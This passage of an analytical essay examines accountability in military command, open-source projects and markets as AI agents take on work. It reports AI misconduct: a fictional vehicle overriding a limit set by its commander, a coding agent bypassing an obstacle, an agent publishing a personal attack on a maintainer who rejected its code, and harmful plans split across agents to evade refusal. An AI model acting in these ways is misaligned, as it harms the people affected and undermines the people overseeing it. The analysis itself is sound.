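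Each group had part of the information. The AWACS crew had spoken to the helicopter crews when they entered the zone, but the helicopters then flew among mountains and faded from the radar. The F-15 pilots believed that nobody was allowed into the zone before them, and did not know that in practice the helicopters were exempt. The helicopters were transmitting the identification code for flights outside the zone, so they did not respond when the F-15s queried them using the code for flights inside it. They were also on a different radio frequency.

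Wickson reported a radar contact, and a controller on the AWACS replied that the scope was clear. When he reported again, the controller acknowledged a signal there but did not mention friendly helicopters. Wickson flew past the helicopters and identified them as Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. His wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, also flew past and said "Tally two". May meant that he could see two helicopters, but Wickson thought he was confirming that they were Hinds. Each pilot then shot one down.

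Scott Snook, an Army officer and organisational researcher, analysed the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). His main explanation is practical drift, his term for the way people's work gradually departs from written procedure. The Army crews, the fighter pilots and the AWACS controllers had each adapted the rules to suit their own jobs. The adaptations mostly made sense locally and caused no trouble while the groups had little to do with one another. On the day they had to coordinate, each group assumed the others were following the original rules.

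The Air Force charged May with 26 counts of negligent homicide but dropped the charges after a preliminary hearing. Wickson testified under immunity. The Air Force also dropped charges against most of the accused AWACS officers, leaving Captain Jim Wang, the senior director of the AWACS controllers, as the only person to face a court-martial. The court acquitted him of dereliction of duty in June 1995. After public anger, the Air Force's chief of staff reviewed the case and barred several of the officers from flying duties for three years.

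No one above the rank of lieutenant colonel was charged. In principle the task force commander was responsible for everything the force did, but the drift had happened between units, under commanders who each had reason to think their own unit was working normally. A rule that holds the top commander responsible makes clear who must explain such an accident. It helps much less in finding anyone to blame, and before the helicopters took off it had not prompted anyone to compare what the three groups were doing.

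### Can the subordinate be a machine?

Hepworth, a researcher at the University of New South Wales, and three colleagues think that mission command can extend to machines. They object to "meaningful human control", for years the usual phrase in debates about autonomous weapons. Definitions vary, but they tend to require a trained and informed operator, a way to intervene in time, a reliable system, and a framework for accountability. The researchers argue that such control assumes overly close supervision. An enemy can jam the link between the operator and the machine, and waiting for a human's approval gives up the speed that made the machine useful. They propose "meaningful human command", in which a human sets the intent and the limits and the machine decides how to act within them.

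The test case is a fictional evacuation. A soldier is bleeding, helicopters cannot come, and the commander turns to an uncrewed ground vehicle run by AI. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one in the open, a partly covered one, and a well-hidden but slow and steep one. The commander picks the partly covered route, tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and orders it to send a recommendation if any detour would add more than 5% to the journey. On the way, the vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3% and needs no approval. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around would add 7%. The vehicle tries to message the commander but has no signal, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the message gets through, and the soldier reaches surgery alive.

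Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise an assessment that Robert Bunker made for the Association of the United States Army in 2020:

| Principle of mission command | Can a machine meet it? Bunker | Can a machine meet it? Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In some contexts | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | In some contexts | Yes |
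| Mission orders | In some contexts | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | In some contexts | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The researchers wrote this story themselves, so it can show what these principles would mean for a machine but not that any machine meets them. The vehicle interprets its orders correctly because they wrote it that way. "Risk acceptance" also seems to mean something different for machines than for people. The vehicle can calculate the odds of a breakdown, perhaps better than a sergeant could, but it does not accept having to answer for the risk if things go wrong, as an officer does.

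The vehicle broke a limit when it took the detour. The commander had asked for a recommendation and had not said what to do without a signal. Hepworth and colleagues treat the decision as good initiative, but if the vehicle had broken down on the detour and the soldier had died, an investigator could have called it disobedience. The coding agent at PocketOS also got around an obstacle in a way nobody had approved and carried on with its job.

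*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) explains why testing may not settle the matter beforehand. In one of its scenarios, a system changes the priorities of several military units as a battle develops. The system may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misread what the commander wanted, and its output can look identical in both cases. An officer can ask a human subordinate why and usually learn something from the answer, but a model's account of its own reasons is weaker evidence.

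Richard and colleagues also describe something like Snook's drift. In one scenario, a system that keeps a record of ships at sea passes it from one watch to the next without marking which entries are its own inferences. Its behaviour changes as the entries build up. Because nobody has altered the software, nothing prompts a new test, and the paperwork still describes the system as it was tested. In another scenario, a country connects its own system, which has different rules of engagement, to a coalition's network. The approved list of connected systems is immediately out of date, and so is the boundary that settled what each country answered for. The Army helicopters in Iraq were in a similar position within an Air Force operation.

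Hepworth and colleagues argue that there is no accountability gap, because people always decide to build, approve and deploy a machine. Those decisions prove that people were involved, but not that any of them had the knowledge and control that blame requires. The paper also says in one place that humans keep accountability throughout, and in another that controls spread across the team ensure it at the level of the whole unit. In ordinary mission command a particular officer answers for the unit, and the proposal would be stronger if it named that officer for cases where the machine acts.

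### When agents delegate to agents

An orchestrator may give work to an agent that passes part of it to another. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose rules for such chains, borrowing several ideas from research on human organisations.

An authority gradient, a term from aviation, is a large difference in rank, skill or experience that stops people from speaking openly. A senior person may overestimate what a junior one understands and give a vague instruction, or the junior person may notice a mistake and say nothing. Agents could fail in both ways. A capable orchestrator might give a weaker agent a task that is too hard for it, and the weaker agent might accept because training has made it too agreeable. Rank was also complicated in the F-15s, where May commanded the squadron but was flying as a captain's wingman.

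A zone of indifference is the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking about them. For current AI systems, Tomašev and colleagues argue, it covers almost anything that does not set off a safety filter. This becomes dangerous as chains of agents get longer, because a small misunderstanding can pass through all of them unquestioned. The fraud agent in the refused insurance claim did this when it accepted 6 May as a settled fact. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when an instruction is permissible but ambiguous in its context. They would also have human overseers stop and check, but only where the stakes or the uncertainty are high, since people who get too many requests start approving them automatically.

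Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability follow the contracts. If a person's assistant, agent A, hires agent B, and B hires agent C, then B answers to A for C's mistakes and can seek compensation from C. The captain answers to the colonel for the company in a similar way. But the person who started the chain cannot realistically check what C does, so they add liability firebreaks. At a firebreak, an agent must either take on full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. They want stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database. A firebreak before the delete command at PocketOS would have put the question to a person.

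Taking on full liability is harder to understand than stopping to ask, because an AI agent has no money of its own and no legal standing to owe any. Tomašev and colleagues suggest deposits that an agent forfeits if its work fails, along with insurance for the people involved. Those could work, but the money would come from a company or a person, who would then be the one really liable. So a firebreak needs a named owner behind each agent that is allowed to accept full liability. Otherwise the chain could end with a program that has accepted liability for a loss it cannot pay.

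They define delegation as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority. The word "transfer" conflicts with military doctrine, under which a commander who delegates keeps his or her own responsibility. Their liability rule is closer to the military view than their definition is.

### Punishment and refusal

Mission command relies on subordinates who can themselves be held to account. The My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, shows why this matters. Lieutenant William Calley said he had been following the orders of his captain, Ernest Medina. In 1971, one court-martial convicted Calley of murder and another acquitted Medina. No one else was convicted for the massacre. If a machine had done what Calley did and the other verdicts had stayed the same, no one would have been convicted at all.

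Article 28 might not fill that gap. It applies when a commander's forces commit crimes, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. A machine that kills civilians by mistake has probably not committed a crime, so there may be no crime for its commander to answer for. Prosecutors could still charge a commander who deliberately used the machine against civilians. They would have more trouble with one who merely should have known it was unreliable, although national military law can often punish neglect of duty, the charge Wang faced.

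People can retrain an agent, withdraw its permissions or switch it off. Tomašev and colleagues would also lower its reputation score, so that it gets less work. These measures may well prevent a repeat, which is one purpose of punishment, but they don't give victims anyone to blame. They deter an agent only if it is designed to respond to such losses, and the incentive works mainly on whoever owns the agent.

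Soldiers and AI models differ less clearly in their ability to refuse. At My Lai, a helicopter pilot named Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers, helped evacuate those villagers, and reported the killings. Under the Rome Statute, a manifestly unlawful order does not excuse the soldier who obeys it. AI models also refuse some requests, and developers can train them to refuse more, so in that narrow sense a model might refuse more dependably than a frightened 19-year-old soldier.

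But a soldier's duty to refuse comes from the law, while an agent's refusals come from the company that trained it and whoever configured it. The military could buy a version without them. Refusal also depends on knowing what the order is for. Tomašev and colleagues note that someone can split a harmful plan into harmless-looking pieces and give each piece to a different agent. Someone can divide a crime among people too, but they sometimes talk to one another and work out what they are part of. A commander of machines loses some of that protection and would have to replace it with checks on the plan as a whole. It is also unclear how many agents one person could check this way.

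### What military rules require

Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. In its summary of the 2023 version, the U.S. Department of Defense says that such weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. People who authorise, direct or operate them must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war.

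The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it bans no type of weapon, as the defence website War on the Rocks points out. The article recommends dropping the phrase "in the loop" because it suggests constant human supervision, which even conventional weapons don't have. Yet a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", and that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". This rules out holding the software responsible but leaves open whether the operator or the general should answer for a mistake. It could also leave most of the blame with an operator who had little time to judge, which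 has been a worry since US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

The policy's wording may already have changed. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the policy was last updated in January 2023. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a draft law that would require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

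Allies word their standards differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes Britain's as "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's as "clear human responsibility shall apply". States discussing autonomous weapons in a United Nations group of governmental experts still have no agreed definition of them. Hepworth and colleagues write that the group has moved away from "meaningful human control" and by 2025 was using "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Principles that states endorsed in 2019 are firmer about who answers. They require humans to remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and call for a responsible chain of human command. They do not specify which person in that chain must answer.

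The U.S. Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover the evacuation vehicle. It might not cover Agent Network either, a system announced in June 2026 whose AI agents will scan intelligence and present commanders with options. CSIS argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. Until the rules count such software as a weapon system, a team of agents could narrow a commander's choices to three targets, and the directive would apply only to the weapon that hit one of them.

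## Open-source projects: shared decisions and signed contributions

A colonel can order a captain to explain a decision, but nobody can order most contributors to an open-source project to do anything. They are volunteers or work for many different companies. The projects publish their source code under licences that let anyone use, change and redistribute it. Banks, hospitals and armies still depend on the software these projects produce.

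The case for this arrangement is that a group with no commander can be accountable if every change is public, signed, reviewed and reversible. When something breaks, anyone can look up which change caused it, who wrote it, who approved it and what they wrote about it at the time, and a maintainer can remove it. Others stop accepting work from people whose changes keep causing trouble. In the invented insurer example, a record like this would have shown that the document agent had read 05/06 as 6 May.

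### One patch on its way into Linux

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers and every Android phone. On 1 July 2026, kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026) posted a patch, or proposed change, called *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* to a public mailing list. The kernel's guidance at the time asked anyone who had used an AI tool to add a line naming the tool and model version. Brauner argued that this gave AI companies free advertising and gave the project little information. His patch replaced the names with "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model).

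*How the development process works*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the usual route for a patch. Developers on the mailing list comment on it first. If it passes this review, the maintainer in charge of that part of the kernel takes it into a separate copy of the code. It then goes into a shared test version, where conflicts with other people's work tend to show up.

Three developers added "Reviewed-by" lines with their names to Brauner's patch. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, wrote that it wasn't his role to set policy and asked the people concerned whether they agreed. He also pointed out that at least one maintainer was already deleting the AI tags before applying patches. Corbet then added his signature under Brauner's. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991, normally does the final merge into the main tree. He had merged the original guidance on 10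 February, according to the file's history log, in a batch of documentation changes from Corbet. By August the published guidance had Brauner's wording.

### What each signer certifies

Brauner's and Corbet's signatures both took the form of a line beginning "Signed-off-by". This line refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that Linux adopted in 2004, after a company called SCO had sued IBM for allegedly copying its code into the kernel. Under the certificate, which Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* reproduces, a signer confirms one of the following:

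- they wrote the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence;
- they based it on earlier work whose licence, as far as they know, allows this;
- they received it from someone who had certified it and have not changed it.

Every signer also agrees that the project may keep and publish the record indefinitely. A maintainer who passes on someone else's patch unchanged can sign under the last of the three options, so the signatures show who passed the code to whom.

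A sign-off does not certify that the code works, or even that the signer thinks it is a good idea. Reviewers who add a "Reviewed-by" line go further, stating that they have examined the patch, think it worthwhile and know of no serious problem with it. They still expressly give no "warranties or guarantees" that it will function properly.

Under the kernel's licence, the GNU General Public License, users take the software as it is and bear the whole risk, including the cost of repairs. If a kernel bug ruins somebody's business, the owner will generally have no claim against Brauner, Corbet or Torvalds, although a company that sold the owner a product containing Linux may be liable. The community answers for the bug by explaining and fixing it, but does not pay compensation. Kernel developers would still pass Rickover's test more easily than most companies, because for any line of code they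 can point to the person who last changed it and the people who accepted the change.

### Settling disputes

Projects mostly try to reach agreement by discussion. They differ in what happens when discussion fails.

Linus Torvalds has the final say over what goes into the Linux kernel. In early 2025 Christoph Hellwig, who helped maintain the kernel's code for direct memory access, rejected new code that would let drivers written in the Rust programming language use that code. Torvalds replied that the new code didn't touch Hellwig's part of the kernel, and that maintainers control their own code but not who uses it. Hellwig gave up the role soon afterwards, and the Rust code was added to the kernel.

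The programming language Python also had a single leader until July 2018. Guido van Rossum, its creator, stepped down after a bitter argument over a small addition to the language, writing that he never again wanted to fight so hard for a change and find so many people despising his decisions. The core developers replaced him with an elected council of five. In 2023 the council accepted a plan to remove the global interpreter lock, which stops Python from running several threads of a program at once. The council reserved the right to undo the entire change if it proved too disruptive.

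Debian, which assembles an operating system from Linux and thousands of other programs, lets its roughly 1,000 developers vote. In 2014 its technical committee split evenly over which program should start up the system, and the chair chose systemd with a casting vote. Opponents forced a vote of all the developers on a related question, and the developers decided that no resolution was necessary.

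| Project | Who settles a dispute | How others can overrule or remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | Torvalds | No formal way |
| Python | A council of five, elected about once a year, with at most two members from one employer | Two-thirds of the core developers who vote can remove a member or the whole council |
| Debian | A leader elected yearly, a technical committee, or a vote of all developers | A vote of all developers |
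| Apache Software Foundation projects | Each project's management committee; one member can block a code change by giving a technical reason | Releases need at least three votes in favour, and more for than against |

### Forks, and who really holds power

Unlike a soldier who disagrees with a general, people who lose a dispute in an open-source project can still fork it, which means copying the code and continuing it under another name. The losers of Debian's argument did this in November 2014 and called their version Devuan. Around the same time, developers of the programming tool Node.js who were unhappy with the company in charge started a fork called io.js. Enough of them left that the two projects merged again in 2015, under a new foundation and a technical committee.

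However, besides the code, a fork needs maintainers, servers, users willing to switch, and a new name, since somebody usually owns the old one. Leaders of a small project have more reason to fear a fork than Torvalds does. Anyone may copy the Linux kernel, and many companies keep modified versions, but a rival would have to attract the roughly 2,000 developers who contribute to each release.

Linux kernel code moves up through a hierarchy, though the kernel's documentation plays down the power this involves. *Feature and driver maintainers* calls Linux "an anarchy held together by (rarely expressed) mutual respect, trust and convenience" and compares a maintainer's job to being on call. *Linux kernel project continuity* describes more than 100 maintainers with their own repositories and a central final step, normally done by Torvalds. Others can do that step if he cannot, as they did for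 a release in 2018, and the project now has a written procedure for finding a replacement. Employers also have power, though it is less visible, because companies pay for most of the work and can move their engineers to something else.

In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior Linux kernel maintainers, removed about a dozen Russian developers from the list of maintainers. The patch was public and signed, but it gave only "various compliance requirements" as the reason. When other developers asked what these were, Linus Torvalds replied that the change was "not getting reverted". Another developer later gave a fuller explanation, which concerned American sanctions. Anyone could easily see from the public record who had made the change, but the record did not oblige them to give reasons, and no member of the project had a vote.

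### The xz Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of data compression programs included in almost every Linux system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The next year several other accounts, probably fake, complained on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand the project over to someone else. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

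In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of the compression program with a backdoor. On certain systems it would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The hostile code sat in the public repository, disguised as test data. The instructions that activated it were only in the packages people downloaded, not in the repository, where a reviewer would normally look.

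Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor by accident. While testing something else in March, he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but few systems in everyday use.

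Several things that are supposed to make open source accountable had failed. Jia Tan's releases carried a valid cryptographic signature, but nobody knew who Jia Tan was. Part of the change was effectively hidden, and the person who should have reviewed the code had written it. Other safeguards worked. An outsider could take the software apart without asking permission, and everyone could go back to an older version. The distributions withdrew the bad versions quickly. Collin, the backdoor's first victim, was the person who answered for it. He returned from a break, explained publicly what he knew, went through Jia Tan's work, and released a clean version in May. No one has publicly identified Jia Tan, whom many researchers suspect of working for a government.

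### The steward in EU law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security rules for products with software in them. Most duties fall on manufacturers, and people who only contribute code to someone else's open-source project have none. The Act places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", which are legal persons, other than manufacturers, that give sustained support to particular open-source software meant for commercial use and keep it viable. Foundations such as Apache's are the obvious candidates.

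A steward must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in development. The authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking these rules. The article that sets out the duties applies from 11 December 2027, although manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026.

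This gives the regulator a more definite contact than a mailing list when a project has no commander, though not a named accountable person. It probably would not have helped with XZ Utils. Collin was an individual, not an organisation with legal personality, so the project had no steward, and the Act does not require anyone to become one.

### Who may sign for an AI

*AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, currently bars AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, sign it and take full responsibility for it. An assistant that finds a bug must leave the result to a human and never send anything itself.

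Other projects have set different rules. In June 2025 QEMU, which makes software for simulating one computer on another, decided to decline any contribution believed to contain AI-generated code. Its maintainers did not see how anyone could honestly sign the certificate for such code while its copyright status remained unsettled. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, adopted a policy in January 2026 that allows AI tools but requires contributors to read everything the tool wrote before asking anyone else to read it. LLVM also bars agents that act in its forums without a human's approval, and reserves its easiest tasks for people who want to learn.

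Linux has kept its rule on signatures but given up on the tag that Brauner simplified. In a reply to Brauner, Corbet (2026) recalled that the tag was meant to let the project find a model's code if a court ruled against that model on copyright or if the model turned out to make a certain type of security mistake. Brauner's change removed the model's name, so the tag could no longer serve either purpose. People were also ignoring the tagging rule. Corbet counted 706 tagged changes in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. According to another reply in the July discussion, nobody could enforce the rule because a contributor could deny having used AI.

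In October Sasha Levin, who had written the original guidance, proposed dropping the requirement. By then about 10% of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 had the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Laurent Pinchart objected that clear expectations are useful even if some people ignore them. Torvalds answered that developers should understand what they are doing whatever tools they use. Kroah-Hartman had opposed the idea in July because the tag was already useful in his part of the kernel, but he now supported it. By early November the guidance no longer asked for the tag. Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, but contributors can explain that in a covering message, which is not kept in the code's permanent history.

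LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile blog post, complains that if the kernel gets worse, nobody will now be able to tell easily whether AI was the cause. That is a real loss. When Torvalds half-jokingly blamed AI for an unusually large test version in September, Constantin's *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* (2026) observed that the tags could have helped to settle whether he was right. But most people who used AI probably left the tag out, so a missing tag was poor evidence that a contributor had not used it. The signature matters more for accountability because it identifies someone who has to answer for the code, whether or not a model wrote it.

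### An agent attacks a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a request to add a small speed improvement to matplotlib. Willison (2026) recounts that the task was labelled "Good first issue" and that the code was clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors. The account, an agent running on software called OpenClaw, replied with a link to a blog post it had published, which attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice and gatekeeping. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quotes Shambaugh as saying that the post framed the refusal "in the language of oppression".

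Matplotlib kept the agent's code out, but the agent didn't need the project's permission to publish a blog post, and at first nobody could say whose agent it was. The operator eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously. According to a later post by Shambaugh, archived by Longterm Wiki, the operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that none of them would see everything it was doing, which also meant that none could easily have traced it. The operator denied telling the agent to attack anyone, and did not explain why it kept running for six days after the blog post.

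The news site Ars Technica also misrepresented Shambaugh when it covered the episode, using quotations he had never written. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had made them up because it couldn't read his site, which blocks AI agents. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated them. Readers knew which publication to complain to, and it issued a statement, but the agent's operator is still anonymous and has suffered no known consequences.

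Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* supposes that if AI agents started writing actuaries' exams, the profession would quickly identify and discipline the people behind them. Actuaries are on a membership list and can lose their licences. Opening a GitHub account requires little more than an email address, so if an open-source project bans an account, its owner can open another.

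### Whether reviewers can keep up

Public review helps little if nobody has time to do it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, estimated in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's security reports were AI-generated junk. Only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. The project's security team had seven members, and each report typically occupied three or four of them for half an hour to three hours. Curl stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

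More accurate reports also cause difficulties. Willy Tarreau, who works on the kernel's security team, wrote in spring 2026 that the team was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Under the kernel's guidance, AI assistants should now reproduce any non-trivial bug, write a fix and test it before a human reports anything, because maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes".

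The figures for ordinary patches have risen less sharply. Releases in 2025 contained roughly 11,000 to 15,000 changes each, and Linux 7.3 contained 18,533, which is a clear increase but far less than a tenfold one. These counts include only the changes that maintainers accepted. If submissions had grown much faster than anyone could read them, the result would be longer waits and more unanswered patches.

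Kernel developers also use AI to review patches. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that they run several leading models on each patch, partly so that they can compare the results and spot anything one model has made up. The reviewing system, Sashiko, now covers many of the kernel's mailing lists. Tabba (2026), in *Citation Needed*, says that it finds real bugs, but that in difficult parts of the kernel it also reports bugs that depend on hardware features that do not exist. Tabba argues that such a report is worse than a missed bug, because it is plausible enough that a maintainer has to spend time disproving it.

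Someone who signs 50 AI-written patches a day may have read them no more carefully than the insurer's reviewer read the 300 refusals. The maintainer who receives them is in a better position than that reviewer, because a project does not owe anyone an answer and can leave a patch unread for months with little harm. Security reports are the exception, because leaving a valid one unread also leaves the flaw open on every machine that runs the code.

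## Markets: coordination without anyone in command

An open-source project has no commander, but its contributors know they are working on the same thing, whereas buyers and sellers in a market often don't know that the others exist. Many economists see this as a strength. They think that if different firms' agents trade with one another, prices can coordinate the agents and liability law can make their owners careful, so nobody has to answer for the result as a whole.

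### Prices and dispersed knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the ground that no planner could have the necessary facts. One person knows that a machine is idle, another that a ship is sailing half empty. Much of this knowledge never reaches the authorities, because statistics lump together things that differ in place or quality. Hayek concluded that decisions belong with the "man on the spot", much as mission command leaves them to the captain at the river. Unlike the captain, who must understand the colonel's purpose, Hayek's trader mainly needs to know the price.

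Suppose a source of tin disappears. The price rises, users of tin economise, and makers of substitutes expand, though hardly any of them know why. Hayek marvelled that this happens "without an order being issued" among tens of thousands of people whom nobody could identify in months of investigation. This anonymity is harmless when people are only saving tin, but if their combined actions hurt somebody, the victim cannot identify them either.

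### Liability as a price for carelessness

Market prices also leave out harm to people outside the deal, but liability law can add the cost of that harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The American judge Learned Hand had proposed a related test in 1947, under which people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

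Suppose a property manager's AI agent orders repairs and a plumbing firm's AI agent books them. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agents will misunderstand each other about which flat needs work, and that a plumber will open the wrong pipe and do $200,000 of damage to the shop downstairs. The expected harm is $2,000 a year. Confirming each job with the tenant would prevent the mistake. This would cost the plumbing firm $1,500 a year, but only $600 for the manager, who already has the tenants' phone numbers.

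| Who is liable | What that party expects to pay each year without a check | Who checks | Total yearly cost, including harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | Nobody | $2,000 |
| The manager | $2,000 | The manager | $600 |
| The plumbing firm | $2,000 | The plumbing firm | $1,500 |
| Ten firms in equal shares, including these two | $200 each | Nobody | $2,000 |
| The manager, who has only $50,000 | $500 | Nobody | $2,000 |
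| The manager, whom the shop can identify one time in four | $500 | Nobody | $2,000 |

Liability works best when it falls on the manager, but it also works when it falls on the plumbing firm, because the firm could save money by paying the manager to make the calls. When ten firms share the loss, each firm's share is too small to justify paying the $600 alone. They could still contribute $60 each if they knew about one another and could agree.

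In the last two rows, the right party is liable but has too little financial reason to prevent the harm. A manager with less than $60,000 to lose gains nothing by spending $600 to prevent a 1% risk, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A manager whom the shop can trace less than 30% of the time also has no financial reason to spend the $600. A contractual cap on liability, such as Anysphere's, has a similar effect between the parties who sign it.

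Compulsory insurance could give the poorer manager a reason to be careful. If the insurer can verify that a manager makes the calls, it can charge that manager about $2,000 less. If it can't, careful and careless managers pay the same premium. All of this also assumes that the firms know the risk exists.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Computer programs were coordinating in financial markets long before language models existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a report on the crash that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's account at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

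At 2:32 p.m., with traders already nervous, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast it had to sell.

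High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first bought some of the contracts, then began selling them to one another. According to the official report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but ended up with only about 200 more than before. This raised trading volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

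By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Meanwhile the disruption had spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

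The report did not name the seller. The press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. The firm replied that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders worsened the crash but did not cause it. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that "there was no one culprit". In 2015 American authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, but the authorities described his orders as one of several contributions to the crash.

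In Hayek's tin market, a price changes because somebody knows something about tin. For several minutes on 6 May, however, prices mostly reflected one program's selling rule and other programs' reactions to it. The fund company could have set a minimum price, probably with little downside. But the damage also depended on how many other firms' programs would sell or withdraw at the same moment, which no single firm could see. The exchange could at least see that its own market was failing, and it had the power to halt trading.

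### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Two years later a single company, Knight Capital, did something comparable. The broker accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how Knight lost more than $460 million in one morning.

In late July 2012, a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges, but missed the eighth. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that showed when a Power Peg order was complete, and did not test the function afterwards. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

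On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which sent them to the market over and over. Knight's staff tried to fix this by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made those servers do the same. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The losses brought it close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and within a year it had combined with another trading firm.

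A company can't weigh the price of a precaution against a risk it hasn't noticed, however much it stands to lose. Knight seemed to have good reason to be careful, since it bore the loss itself and a second technician could have caught the mistake. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The previous October, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on test data, and it then fixed little beyond that fault.

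The market access rule is meant to address this by requiring precautions directly. The SEC had proposed the rule before the flash crash and adopted it in November 2010. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits, including orders from customers who trade through the broker's access. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

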